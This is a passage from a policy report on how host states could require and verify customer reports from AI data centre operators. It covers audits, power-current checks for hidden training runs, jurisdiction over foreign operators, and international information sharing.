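Banks must also tell the authorities about transactions that might involve a crime. In the United States these suspicious-activity reports go to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime office. It received 4.8 million in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 4.3 million in 2022, according to its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

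Investigators do use the database, which also holds reports of large cash payments and foreign accounts. Officials searched it nearly 64 million times that year. The tax authority's criminal investigators found at least one report linked to the main suspect in 88.6% of the cases they opened, but only 11.7% of their investigations began with a report. The database seems to be more useful for learning about known suspects than for identifying new ones. The same might be true of customer reports made to a host state. They would have helped Karremans answer Teunissen's question about Middenmeer, but they might not have prompted anyone in his ministry to ask it.

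It is unclear how many of the 4.8 million reports anyone acts on. Roughly 20,000, or about 0.4%, concerned subjects of investigations in five FBI programmes. The overall share must be higher, because hundreds of other agencies also use the database.

The cost is even less certain. FinCEN estimates that deregulation has saved businesses $10 billion, according to *Evolving AML/CFT Expectations and Enforcement Priorities*, a commentary by the law firm Sidley. That figure gives little idea of what businesses still spend.

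### Where banking is a poor guide

Cloud reporting has some advantages over financial reporting. A host might have a few hundred large tenants to follow, whereas about 335,000 American businesses and other filers send reports to FinCEN. Money can cross several borders in a day, but a rented cluster usually stays in one building for months, and the operator meters its use throughout. The firms in the email experiment were selling a product that costs between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars. Spring's contract was worth far more, and Nscale paid for a background check. The experiment is therefore a better guide to customers just above the reporting threshold than to the largest ones.

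The main difference in the other direction is revenue. A large bank can usually afford to lose a suspicious customer, but Nscale would have lost most of its revenue without Spring. An operator that dependent on one tenant has little reason to look hard at it, and the experiment with the premium suggests that firms look less hard when a customer pays well. Nscale did check Spring, but it had a lender that cared about American export rules. Banks also risk penalties, and FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion of them in the 2025 fiscal year.

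Bank staff also know what to look for, such as cash deposits just below the $10,000 at which the bank has to file a report. Operators have no comparable list of warning signs for AI workloads.

### False names, missing customers and wrong labels

A customer report can fail in three ways, and each calls for different checks.

| Error | Example | Checks that could expose it | What could defeat them |
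|---|---|---|---|
| False identity | The report names a nominee as the tenant's owner | Ownership registers, loan records, an audit of the operator's KYC files | Registers that accept whatever owners declare |
| Unreported customer | The operator files nothing about a tenant with 2,000 chips | Chip counts, billing logs, accounts, site electricity use, whistleblowers | False logs, or booking the chips to another customer |
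| Wrong workload label | The report gives "inference" for a cluster that is training | Telemetry, supply current, the tenant's line of business | Disguised training, or machines the tenant controls |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, similarly distinguishes checking companies' declared uses of computing from making sure they have declared every use. An official who suspects that a report contains a false name or label can start from that report, which isn't possible when a workload was never reported.

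**False identity.** Looking up a company's owner in a register may not expose a false identity, because many registers record what owners declare without asking for proof. In 2022, Findley and colleagues reported that the British register included a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven", and a Mr XXXXXX. Britain has since started requiring directors and major owners to verify their identity. That should remove invented people, but a nominee with a genuine passport would still pass.

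The regulator can also check how the operator reached its answer. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes that accredited auditors review the KYC checks that chip sellers carry out. Auditors could do the same for cloud operators by sampling tenants, tracing their owners again and comparing the results with the reports.

A host could copy the email experiment by having officials set up a shell company, ask operators for 400 chips and see what questions the operators asked. This would be an inexpensive test of how operators treat mid-sized customers. It would not work for very large contracts, because an invented company could not get through months of negotiation.

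**Unreported customers.** The best place to find a missing customer is the operator's own records. Avellar and Grunewald suggest auditing the computing capacity that cloud companies provide to each customer. Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s. The operator has reported the tenants that rent 6,000 of them, and says that small customers use another 1,500 and the remaining 2,500 are idle. An auditor would compare these figures with the allocation log and the invoices, and might find that somebody is paying for 2,000 of the "idle" chips.

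An auditor could also check an operator's customer reports against its accounts, because operators rarely provide computing for free. If Nscale had left Spring out of its reports, an auditor comparing them with its 2025 accounts would have found nearly three-quarters of its revenue unexplained.

Electricity use can support these checks at smaller sites. On the earlier assumption of 1.4 kW per chip, 2,000 busy H100s draw 2.8 MW. That is a fifth of what a site with 10,000 busy chips would use, so the regulator could reasonably ask why supposedly idle chips needed so much power. At a 100 MW site it would be under 3%, which a change in the weather or in other tenants' workloads could hide. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) shows that a power reading alone limits hidden computing only weakly, because an operator can run its declared work more efficiently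 than it admits and use the saved energy for hidden work.

All of these checks need a reliable count of the chips on the site. Inspectors can compare serial numbers with the operator's inventory and with customs invoices, but they should also check that the machines work. In a 2026 American case described by Avellar and Grunewald, prosecutors allege that smugglers put copied labels on dummy servers to replace real servers they had already sent to China. One of the defendants allegedly posed as an assistant from the data centre's local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald consider site visits highly effective but too expensive for routine use by BIS. Visits should be easier for a host state, whose inspectors can usually reach the site by car or train.

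International nuclear inspectors relied heavily on visits to individual facilities in the 1980s and missed Iraq's secret weapons programme. A regulator that examined only the sites operators had told it about could miss undisclosed data centres in the same way, so it should also look for them in grid-connection and customs records.

Once the regulator has a company's name, it can ask every operator whether the company is a customer. In a country with 20 operators, it could do this by email. American investigators ask banks the same kind of question through FinCEN. In the 2025 fiscal year they made 1,065 requests about 6,883 people and organisations and received 64,259 positive responses.

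An operator that falsifies its logs and invoices consistently might deceive every auditor, but some of its staff would know. Employees were among The Guardian's sources on Unit 8200. A host state could legally protect whistleblowers even if they have signed confidentiality agreements, and the protection should cover people who work for tenants, resellers and landlords. It would probably receive few tips. FinCEN, whose whistleblower programme covers the whole American financial system, evaluated 198 new tips, complaints and referrals in the 2025 fiscal year.

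A regulator could look for mislabeled workloads by comparing the declared workload with the tenant's business. This check would flag the whisky importer Agencia, but Agencia had announced its change of business, so the mismatch would not show that a report was false. Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of this kind of check as low. The regulator has to examine the machines to get better evidence.

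### Comparing the current with the declaration

The telemetry and H200 power studies described earlier used examples of training to build a classifier. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), published on 24 November, describes a method that needs no such examples. The inspector records the current a chip draws while it does the work its user has declared. A statistical model learns that pattern and later raises an alarm if the current looks different.

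Kimpson clamped a probe to a power cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current at about 200,000 readings a second. The chip ran a small language model with 168 million parameters, and the declared work was reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle. The software scored five-second windows of current, each starting one second after the last, and raised an alarm when three of five consecutive scores were too high.

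Kimpson then tried five ways of hiding training. In one, training ran alongside the declared inference on spare capacity, and in another, the chip alternated between the two. The check flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. One day's recordings included 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, some barely five seconds long. The check detected all of them, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

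That false-alarm figure comes mostly from idle time, because the chip generated answers for only about 28 minutes of the 8.8 hours. The check raised no alarm in those 28 minutes, but with so little data, the true rate for that work could be as high as six an hour. Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean about 260 an hour across Spring's 2,304 chips. An inspector could ignore isolated alarms and wait for many chips to raise one together, as should happen in a large training run. Kimpson tested only one chip, so nobody knows how well this would work.

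The check also depends on honest recordings of the declared work. When Kimpson included only answer generation in the recordings, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle, so an inspector would quickly notice that something was wrong. The method uses one set of recordings to teach the model the declared work and a second set to decide how unusual the current must be to set off the alarm. Faults in the second set can go unnoticed. Adding 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of these recordings made the check miss the best-hidden training completely. A simple test would not have revealed the problem, because the alarm stayed off during declared work and the check still caught undisguised training.

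Recordings from a single session are not enough either. In a rougher trial, a model fitted to a few minutes of one session wrongly flagged 29% of the same work on other days.

An alarm means that the chip is doing work its user did not declare, but that work may not be training. Undeclared work unrelated to AI kept the alarm on almost continuously. The method might suit a tenant that runs the same few models all year. An AI laboratory with a long queue of small experiments would have to declare and record each kind of work, and Kimpson did not test how well the check works with a long list. The study also did not test the disguise that had been hardest for the earlier classifiers to handle, and the simulated operator did not adapt its methods to the check.

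### What such a check needs on site

Someone has to open the servers and fit a probe to the power cable of every chip the regulator wants to monitor. The equipment then needs seals or locks, because Kimpson assumes the operator cannot touch the probe. Inspectors also have to attend recordings on several days and make sure no training runs during them. On bare metal, the tenant would have to run its declared work for the inspectors. The inspectors would also occasionally need to run disguised training on the same chips to test the alarm, which would take the chips away from a paying customer.

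At two bytes per reading, each probe produces about 35 GB of data a day, and Spring's cluster would produce about 80 TB. A computer at the site would therefore have to analyse the readings and send the regulator only the alarms. This would also protect tenants, who would have good reason to object if raw readings left the building. Kimpson, Baker and Graham cite earlier research showing that an observer can work out an AI model's design from the magnetic signals a chip gives off.

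Monitoring only a sample of chips would be cheaper. If a hidden training run used a quarter of a cluster, a random sample of 20 chips would include at least one used in the run 99.7% of the time. But the operator would see which chips had probes and could run the training on others. Inspectors would therefore have to move the probes without notice. They would also need new recordings of the declared work, unless recordings from one chip were valid for another, which Kimpson did not test.

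An audit of billing logs needs much less access. The auditor can work in the operator's office, or remotely if the operator provides complete records, and visit the server hall only to count chips. A host should probably start with this audit and treat current probes as experimental until someone has tested them on a full cluster.

### Who would read the reports?

A host state could check these reports with a much smaller operation than the American one, in which FinCEN trained 15,300 users of its database in the 2025 fiscal year. Suppose a host receives quarterly reports on 300 large tenants, and each report takes half a day to check. That would take 600 working days a year, or three full-time staff at 200 days each. Twenty site audits a year, each taking two people three weeks, would require another three staff.

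Finding qualified people may be harder than paying for six posts. The office would need someone who can trace ownership through foreign registers and an accountant who can reconcile invoices with allocation logs. It would also need an engineer who knows data centre hardware and another who has trained large models and can tell whether the telemetry fits the declared workload. Operators and AI companies want the same engineers and can usually pay more. A small country might share engineers with its neighbours or hire them for individual audits.

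Avellar and Grunewald say BIS already lacks the money and technology to enforce its own rules properly, and they want it to accredit private auditors. No such scheme exists yet. If each operator chose and paid its own auditor, the auditor could become as reluctant to find problems as an operator that depends on one big tenant. The regulator could avoid this by assigning the auditors itself and paying them from a fee charged to all operators.

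Avellar and Grunewald also suggest using language models to review documents. The models could compare company names across hundreds of reports and find missing entries. But a complete report can still be wrong. In 2021 the president of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets the international rules against money laundering, complained that most banks and companies check that forms are filled in correctly without looking at the real risks. The regulator's staff would need enough time to call an operator about a report that was complete but made no commercial sense.

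## Can a host impose the duty on a foreign operator?

A regulator needs the legal power to make a foreign company file customer reports before it can check them. The host state clearly has power over the building and any local subsidiary that runs it. But the customer may have signed its contract with another company in the group, and the account records may be in another country. For example, Norwegian inspectors can enter the hall at Glomfjord but cannot search Nscale's head office in London.

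### Records held abroad

States usually order a company within their jurisdiction to produce its records, wherever they are stored. The best-known law of this kind is the CLOUD Act, which the United States passed in 2018 after Microsoft refused to hand over emails stored in Dublin. An American prosecutor with a warrant can now require a cloud company to produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", whichever country the data is in.

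This wording would help a host less than it helps the United States, because an American parent company controls its Irish subsidiary's records, but the subsidiary does not normally control its parent's. A host could address this by requiring the local company to hold its own copy of the customer records. If the parent refused to supply them, the local company would be breaking the law and the regulator could fine it.

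Norway already has some of the necessary powers. Under the government's *Datasenterforskrift* (2024), a regulation on data centres, operators must register and name a representative who can meet officials in person and has the authority and knowledge to answer them. They must describe their services and state how much electrical power they subscribe to. The only customers they must list are Norwegian public bodies, so they would not have to declare a contract with a company such as ByteDance. The communications regulator, Nkom, can demand further information when it supervises operators, according to its *Tilsynsrapport kartleggingstilsyn datasenter 2025* (2025).

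In January 2025 the Norwegian government proposed a broader duty. Its *Forslag til endringer i datasenterforskriften (nasjonal sikkerhet og kriminalitetsbekjempelse i datasentre)* (2025) would make operators keep up-to-date customer information available for national security and crime-fighting. The legal basis is section 3-7 of the Electronic Communications Act, according to DLA Piper's *Proposed Changes to the Norwegian Data Center Regulation*. The Legal 500's *Building For Compliance, Not Just For Capacity* (October 2026), a lawyers' guide, mentions responsibility for "customer and equipment information", which suggests that some version of the duty is now in force. If so, Nkom could ask Nscale who its customers at Glomfjord are, but, as with India's rule, it would receive nothing until it asked.

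The guide also explains that an operator in Norway is anyone who is paid to provide space, power, cooling or physical security for other people's equipment, or who runs a data centre of more than 0.5 MW for its own business. A cloud company that leases space and uses it only to offer its own software generally doesn't count. The operator is then the landlord, whose only customer may be the cloud company. The definition is less clear about a neocloud that rents out chips in somebody else's building, so a reporting law should name such companies explicitly. Where one site has several operators, each remains responsible for its own duties even if their contract assigns the work to one of them, so a landlord and a neocloud could not both avoid the duty by claiming that the other was responsible.

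### Conflicts with other laws

A host will have more difficulty if the operator's home state forbids it to comply. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act generally prevents cloud companies from giving the contents of customers' communications to a foreign government, unless an exception applies, such as an agreement under the CLOUD Act. It does not prevent them from disclosing records about a customer, such as its name and bills. A customer report needs only these records, so Microsoft could probably file one with a host without breaking this law.

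China's Data Security Law of 2021 could cause more trouble, because it forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement authorities without government approval. If a Chinese cloud company ran a data centre in Malaysia but kept its customer records in Hangzhou, it might need permission from Beijing to report to the Malaysian regulator. Requiring the company to keep the records in Malaysia as well would reduce the problem.

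Britain, Nscale's home state, also has a blocking law, the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980. It lets ministers forbid a company from giving a foreign authority commercial documents held outside that authority's territory. But ministers would first have to decide that the request threatened British sovereignty, security or foreign relations, which seems unlikely if Norway is asking about chips in Norway.

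Inside the EU, the member state where an online service is established normally regulates it, so other member states may be unable to impose the duty. In 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that Italy could not make platforms established elsewhere in the EU, including Airbnb's Irish company, register and file information about their finances. A Dutch law requiring Microsoft's Irish company to report its cloud customers could fail for the same reason, although EU law allows some exceptions for public security. The Dutch law would be more likely to survive a challenge if it placed the duty on the company that runs the building in Middenmeer. An EU law imposing the duty would avoid the problem.

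Operators can also object that they have promised their customers confidentiality. Norsk Datasenterindustri, the Norwegian industry association, raised this objection to the 2025 proposal. It also complained that the term "customer" was unclear and that the text did not limit the offences for which officials could seek information. It did not oppose giving information to Nkom in principle. Confidentiality agreements usually allow disclosures required by law, so a statutory duty would normally override them, but a voluntary request like the one the Dutch government made to Microsoft would not.

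### What could the host withhold?

A host can also make reporting on customers a condition of something the operator needs. The options differ mainly in which sites they cover and what the host can do if the operator stops reporting.

| What the operator needs | Sites covered | Penalty for not reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Planning consent | New buildings and extensions | Enforcement against a finished building |
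| Grid connection | New or larger connections | Disconnection, which would affect every tenant |
| Subsidy or tax exemption | Sites whose operators claim it | Loss of the benefit |
| Public contract | Operators that sell to the government | Loss of the government's business |
| General licence | All sites, if the law includes existing ones | Fines, or loss of the licence |

**Planning consent** usually comes from a local authority, which approves a building before anyone knows who all the tenants will be. Local officials would also find it hard to judge a report on ByteDance. Moving the decision to national government can meet resistance. In a letter published by Stortinget, Norway's parliament, a minister argued that a national licence would break radically with a system in which municipalities play an important part.

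**Grid connections** give the host more leverage because electricity is scarce. But a condition on new connections would miss sites already connected. According to TechRadar's *We want data centers in Norway, but we can’t have all types*, Norway has about 800 MW of data centres connected and has reserved another 4.2 GW. Statnett's halt on new connections, announced in November 2026, does not affect projects already connected or approved, so a condition introduced with it would not have covered Glomfjord.

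**Subsidies** can extend the duty to existing sites if operators need them repeatedly. Malaysia exempts some data centre companies from import duty and sales tax on equipment. Since January 2026 it has decided applications case by case, subject to compliance, according to the *Policy Update on Import Duty and Sales Tax Exemptions* (2026) from MDEC, its digital economy agency. Operators replace AI chips every few years, so Malaysia could ask for customer reports each time they apply to exempt new ones. An operator that valued secrecy more than the exemption could pay the tax instead.

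Public contracts would influence the hyperscalers, which want governments as customers. A neocloud that depends on one private tenant has no government business to lose. Faster permits may soon be another inducement in the EU. The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would create zones where a data centre permit takes no more than 12 months, according to The Legal 500's *Data Centres* (2026). A host could ask for customer reports in return for the faster permit, if the final law allowed it.

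**A general licence** has the widest reach. Norwegian opposition politicians proposed one that would have required openness about a data centre's owners and customers, according to Stortinget's *Innst. 140 S (2025–2026)*. In March 2026 parliament instead adopted two resolutions, which asked the government to assess the effects of further data centre development and to propose a ban on new crypto-mining centres, according to Schjødt's *New resolutions on data centres from the Norwegian Parliament* (2026). Eight months later the government announced its own licensing scheme. Qazinform's *Norway moves to license data centers as AI demand strains power grid* reports that the scheme will also cover existing data centres, so it could apply to Glomfjord. The criteria ministers announced concern the sectors a site serves, and press reports mention no duty to name customers.

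A host could hardly close a large cloud site over one late report, since hospitals or ministries might be running on the same servers. The law therefore needs penalties between a warning letter and closure, such as daily fines or a ban on adding chips until the operator reports. In Norway, the regulator could at least use the list of public-sector customers to see which services a closure would interrupt.

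### Would operators go elsewhere?

Heim and colleagues warn that a country acting alone may drive operators and customers to places with weaker rules, partly because customers can use a data centre from anywhere. In 2023, Egan and Heim cited an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide with more than 10 MW, enough power for a large training run. A minority of them contained specialised AI hardware, but nobody knew exactly how many.

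OpenAI's decision to pause Stargate UK is weak evidence about reporting duties. OpenAI had planned to use up to 8,000 Nvidia chips in Britain at first, and possibly 31,000 later, in a partnership with Nscale. On 9 April 2026 it paused the project and said it would go ahead under "the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026).

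Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* links the remark about regulation to copyright, because the government had recently backed away from letting AI companies train freely on copyrighted works. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, called this reason "laughable" because other European countries had similar rules. Bill McCluggage, a former government IT official, suspected that OpenAI was reducing its risks before a stock-market listing and might be pressing ministers for more support. City AM's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK project over energy costs and regulation* adds that Britain has high industrial electricity prices and long waits for grid connections. None of these accounts mentions customer reporting, which Britain did not require.

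Later, in October, Microsoft withdrew from a British AI data centre project because of power delays (Patrizio, 2026, *Microsoft exits UK AI data center project over electricity delays*). A quarterly form about customers the operator already bills is a small burden compared with waiting months or years for power.

OpenAI could pause cheaply because little had been built. At Cobalt Park, the only site it had named, nobody had applied for permission to expand the existing data centre. An investor's bargaining position weakens once it has built something, a pattern political scientists call the obsolescing bargain. AI data centres fit this pattern imperfectly, since much of their cost is in servers that the operator can move. Nscale could have moved Spring's roughly 288 servers, but it would have needed another hall with about 4 MW of power and suitable cooling, and a tenant willing to wait.

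Sites with power also seem to find new tenants quickly. A week after the British pause, Nscale announced that Microsoft would rent more than 30,000 Nvidia chips at Narvik in northern Norway, on a 230 MW campus originally planned for OpenAI. ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?* (2026) also cites a Bloomberg report that Google would take the British capacity OpenAI had given up. OpenAI told ITPro that it still expected to use computing power in Norway, but through Microsoft. A Norwegian customer report might therefore name only Microsoft, unless Microsoft also had to disclose who was using the chips.

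Norway has so many data centre applicants that losing a few would do it little harm. By 9 November 2026, Statnett had received applications for 26,000 MW of new connections that year, and data centres accounted for 75% of that capacity, according to The Straits Times. That is 19,500 MW, about 24 times the data centre capacity already connected. The government also wants to restrict global cloud companies' access to land and power.

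Malaysia has more to lose, because data centres accounted for 35.2% of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times. The newspaper's *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* reports a worst-case estimate by CIMB, a Malaysian bank, that the new American chip restrictions could reduce the country's economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points. The estimate assumes six months of disruption and a quarter of construction postponed. A reporting duty would be much less disruptive, but the estimate explains why Malaysian ministers might be nervous about giving operators another reason to hesitate.

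Tenants can leave more easily than operators, because they can let a contract expire and rent chips in another country. Egan and Heim expected customers who value privacy highly to leave first, and those may include the tenants a host most wants to identify. Some governments would count their departure as a success, but a government that wanted to know what these tenants were doing would lose its chance to find out.

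### Pressure from the home state

An operator's home state may be able to pressure it into dropping a tenant. Oracle had reportedly agreed to rent Tencent about 100,000 advanced AI chips for five years, in several data centres in Southeast Asia. According to a Reuters story in Business Standard, *Oracle abandons $7 billion Tencent AI deal under Trump's pressure* (2026), the Financial Times reported that Oracle cancelled the contract after American officials raised concerns. Reuters could not verify this, and neither company commented. Officials from Guangdong, Tencent's home province, had also asked Tencent to support Chinese chips, so American pressure may not have been the only reason.

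If the Reuters report is right, the American government got what it wanted from Oracle about two weeks before its remote-access rule took effect. Oracle has its headquarters in the United States and relies on American chips, so it had good reason to comply. The report mentions no Southeast Asian government, although the data centres were in the region. A host can refuse Oracle a building or a connection, but that affects Oracle's business only in that country, while the American government can affect it everywhere.

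### Asking the home state for information

A host with less leverage could ask the home state to share what it already collects, as Malaysia has done. On 1 December 2026 the trade minister, Johari, told parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips", and said he had asked the United States for a list, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* reports that he had already argued that the United States should tell Malaysia which companies intended to bring in chips. Malaysian officials want the names so they can keep records and check whether anyone re-exports the chips.

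A list of importers would fill a gap in Malaysia's customs information, but it would not identify tenants. The American rule of November 2026 comes closer because it requires exporters to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). But the exporters hold those records, which mainly concern ownership or control from the embargoed countries, so Malaysia would learn little about a large European or American tenant.

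Relying on the home state also means accepting its priorities and timing. Singapore learned of the American inquiry into Megaspeed only when US officials came to inspect the company. The two governments' interests may conflict. If an American intelligence agency rented chips in Ireland, for example, the US government would be very unlikely to tell the Irish regulator.

Heim and colleagues suggest that, under agreements with close allies, American operators would report a customer to the government of the country where the customer is based, and that government would share some information with Washington in return. This would ease European worries about reporting to the United States, but the customer's country may not be the host. If Nscale had been American, its report on Spring would have gone to Singapore under such an agreement, and Norway would have received nothing. The agreement would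 need to add the host as a second recipient.

### A common scheme among hosts

Heim and colleagues give two main reasons for a common scheme. It would reduce the contradictory demands that operators with sites in many countries can face from their home state and their hosts, and it would reduce the incentive to move to another country. They suggest a counterpart to the Financial Action Task Force, the anti-money-laundering body, to align national schemes and help governments exchange information.

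Heim and colleagues recognise that governments may have less reason to cooperate on computing than on organised crime and terrorist financing, which most states want to stop. Some may see light oversight of AI as a way to attract investment, as Ireland did with low corporate taxes. Countries building their own computing capacity may also lose interest in common rules. Heim and colleagues therefore consider a "club" whose members would get access to advanced chips if they apply the scheme. The club could hurt American chip companies, and it would work only while the United States and its partners lead in chipmaking.

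The club would also give the United States a large say over what hosts must collect, and the reaction to earlier American laws suggests that many would resent this. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) describes a political and popular backlash in France against the CLOUD Act. French AI experts later warned President Macron that the American plan for customer reports threatened privacy and trade secrets, and could "reinforce American dominance" by slowing AI development elsewhere. Allison and Triolo think other governments might also be wary of letting Washington order a cloud company to cut off a customer when it was unclear how Washington would decide.

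Allison and Triolo prefer a system in which AI developers report to their own governments, which then share selected information under agreed criteria. Cloud companies would confirm that a developer had reported, but would not routinely send details of foreign training runs to the United States. Allison and Triolo acknowledge that governments would still have to deal with developers from countries outside the agreement. ByteDance would be one of these developers unless China joined, so a host could not rely on China's government for a report and would need one from the operator.

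Customers have their own reasons to fear shared reports. Heim and colleagues note that China's intelligence law requires companies to help with state intelligence work, and that in 2022 the US government used a surveillance law to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts. The EU's highest court has struck down two arrangements for transferring personal data to the United States because they did not protect Europeans' privacy well enough. Confidential computing could reassure some customers about their data, but it would not protect the report.

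Hosts could limit the risk by sharing very little. To check whether ByteDance's total capacity in Norway and Iceland exceeded a threshold, the two countries would need to exchange only the parent company's registration number and the aggregate TPP in each country. They could leave out dates, chip-hours and declared workloads, which reveal more about a customer's plans, and ask for a full report only if the total was high. Royce Tan, the Malaysian analyst, likewise wants a secure and confidential channel that lets authorities identify affected sites without exposing commercial information.

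Neighbouring countries could start such an exchange without waiting for a worldwide body. Heim and colleagues mention the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) as a regional forum for common rules. Its members Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand all now need American licences for advanced chips, so they have a shared reason to collect similar information. They also compete for the same data centres, so an agreement would have to stop members from advertising that they require less information than their neighbours.
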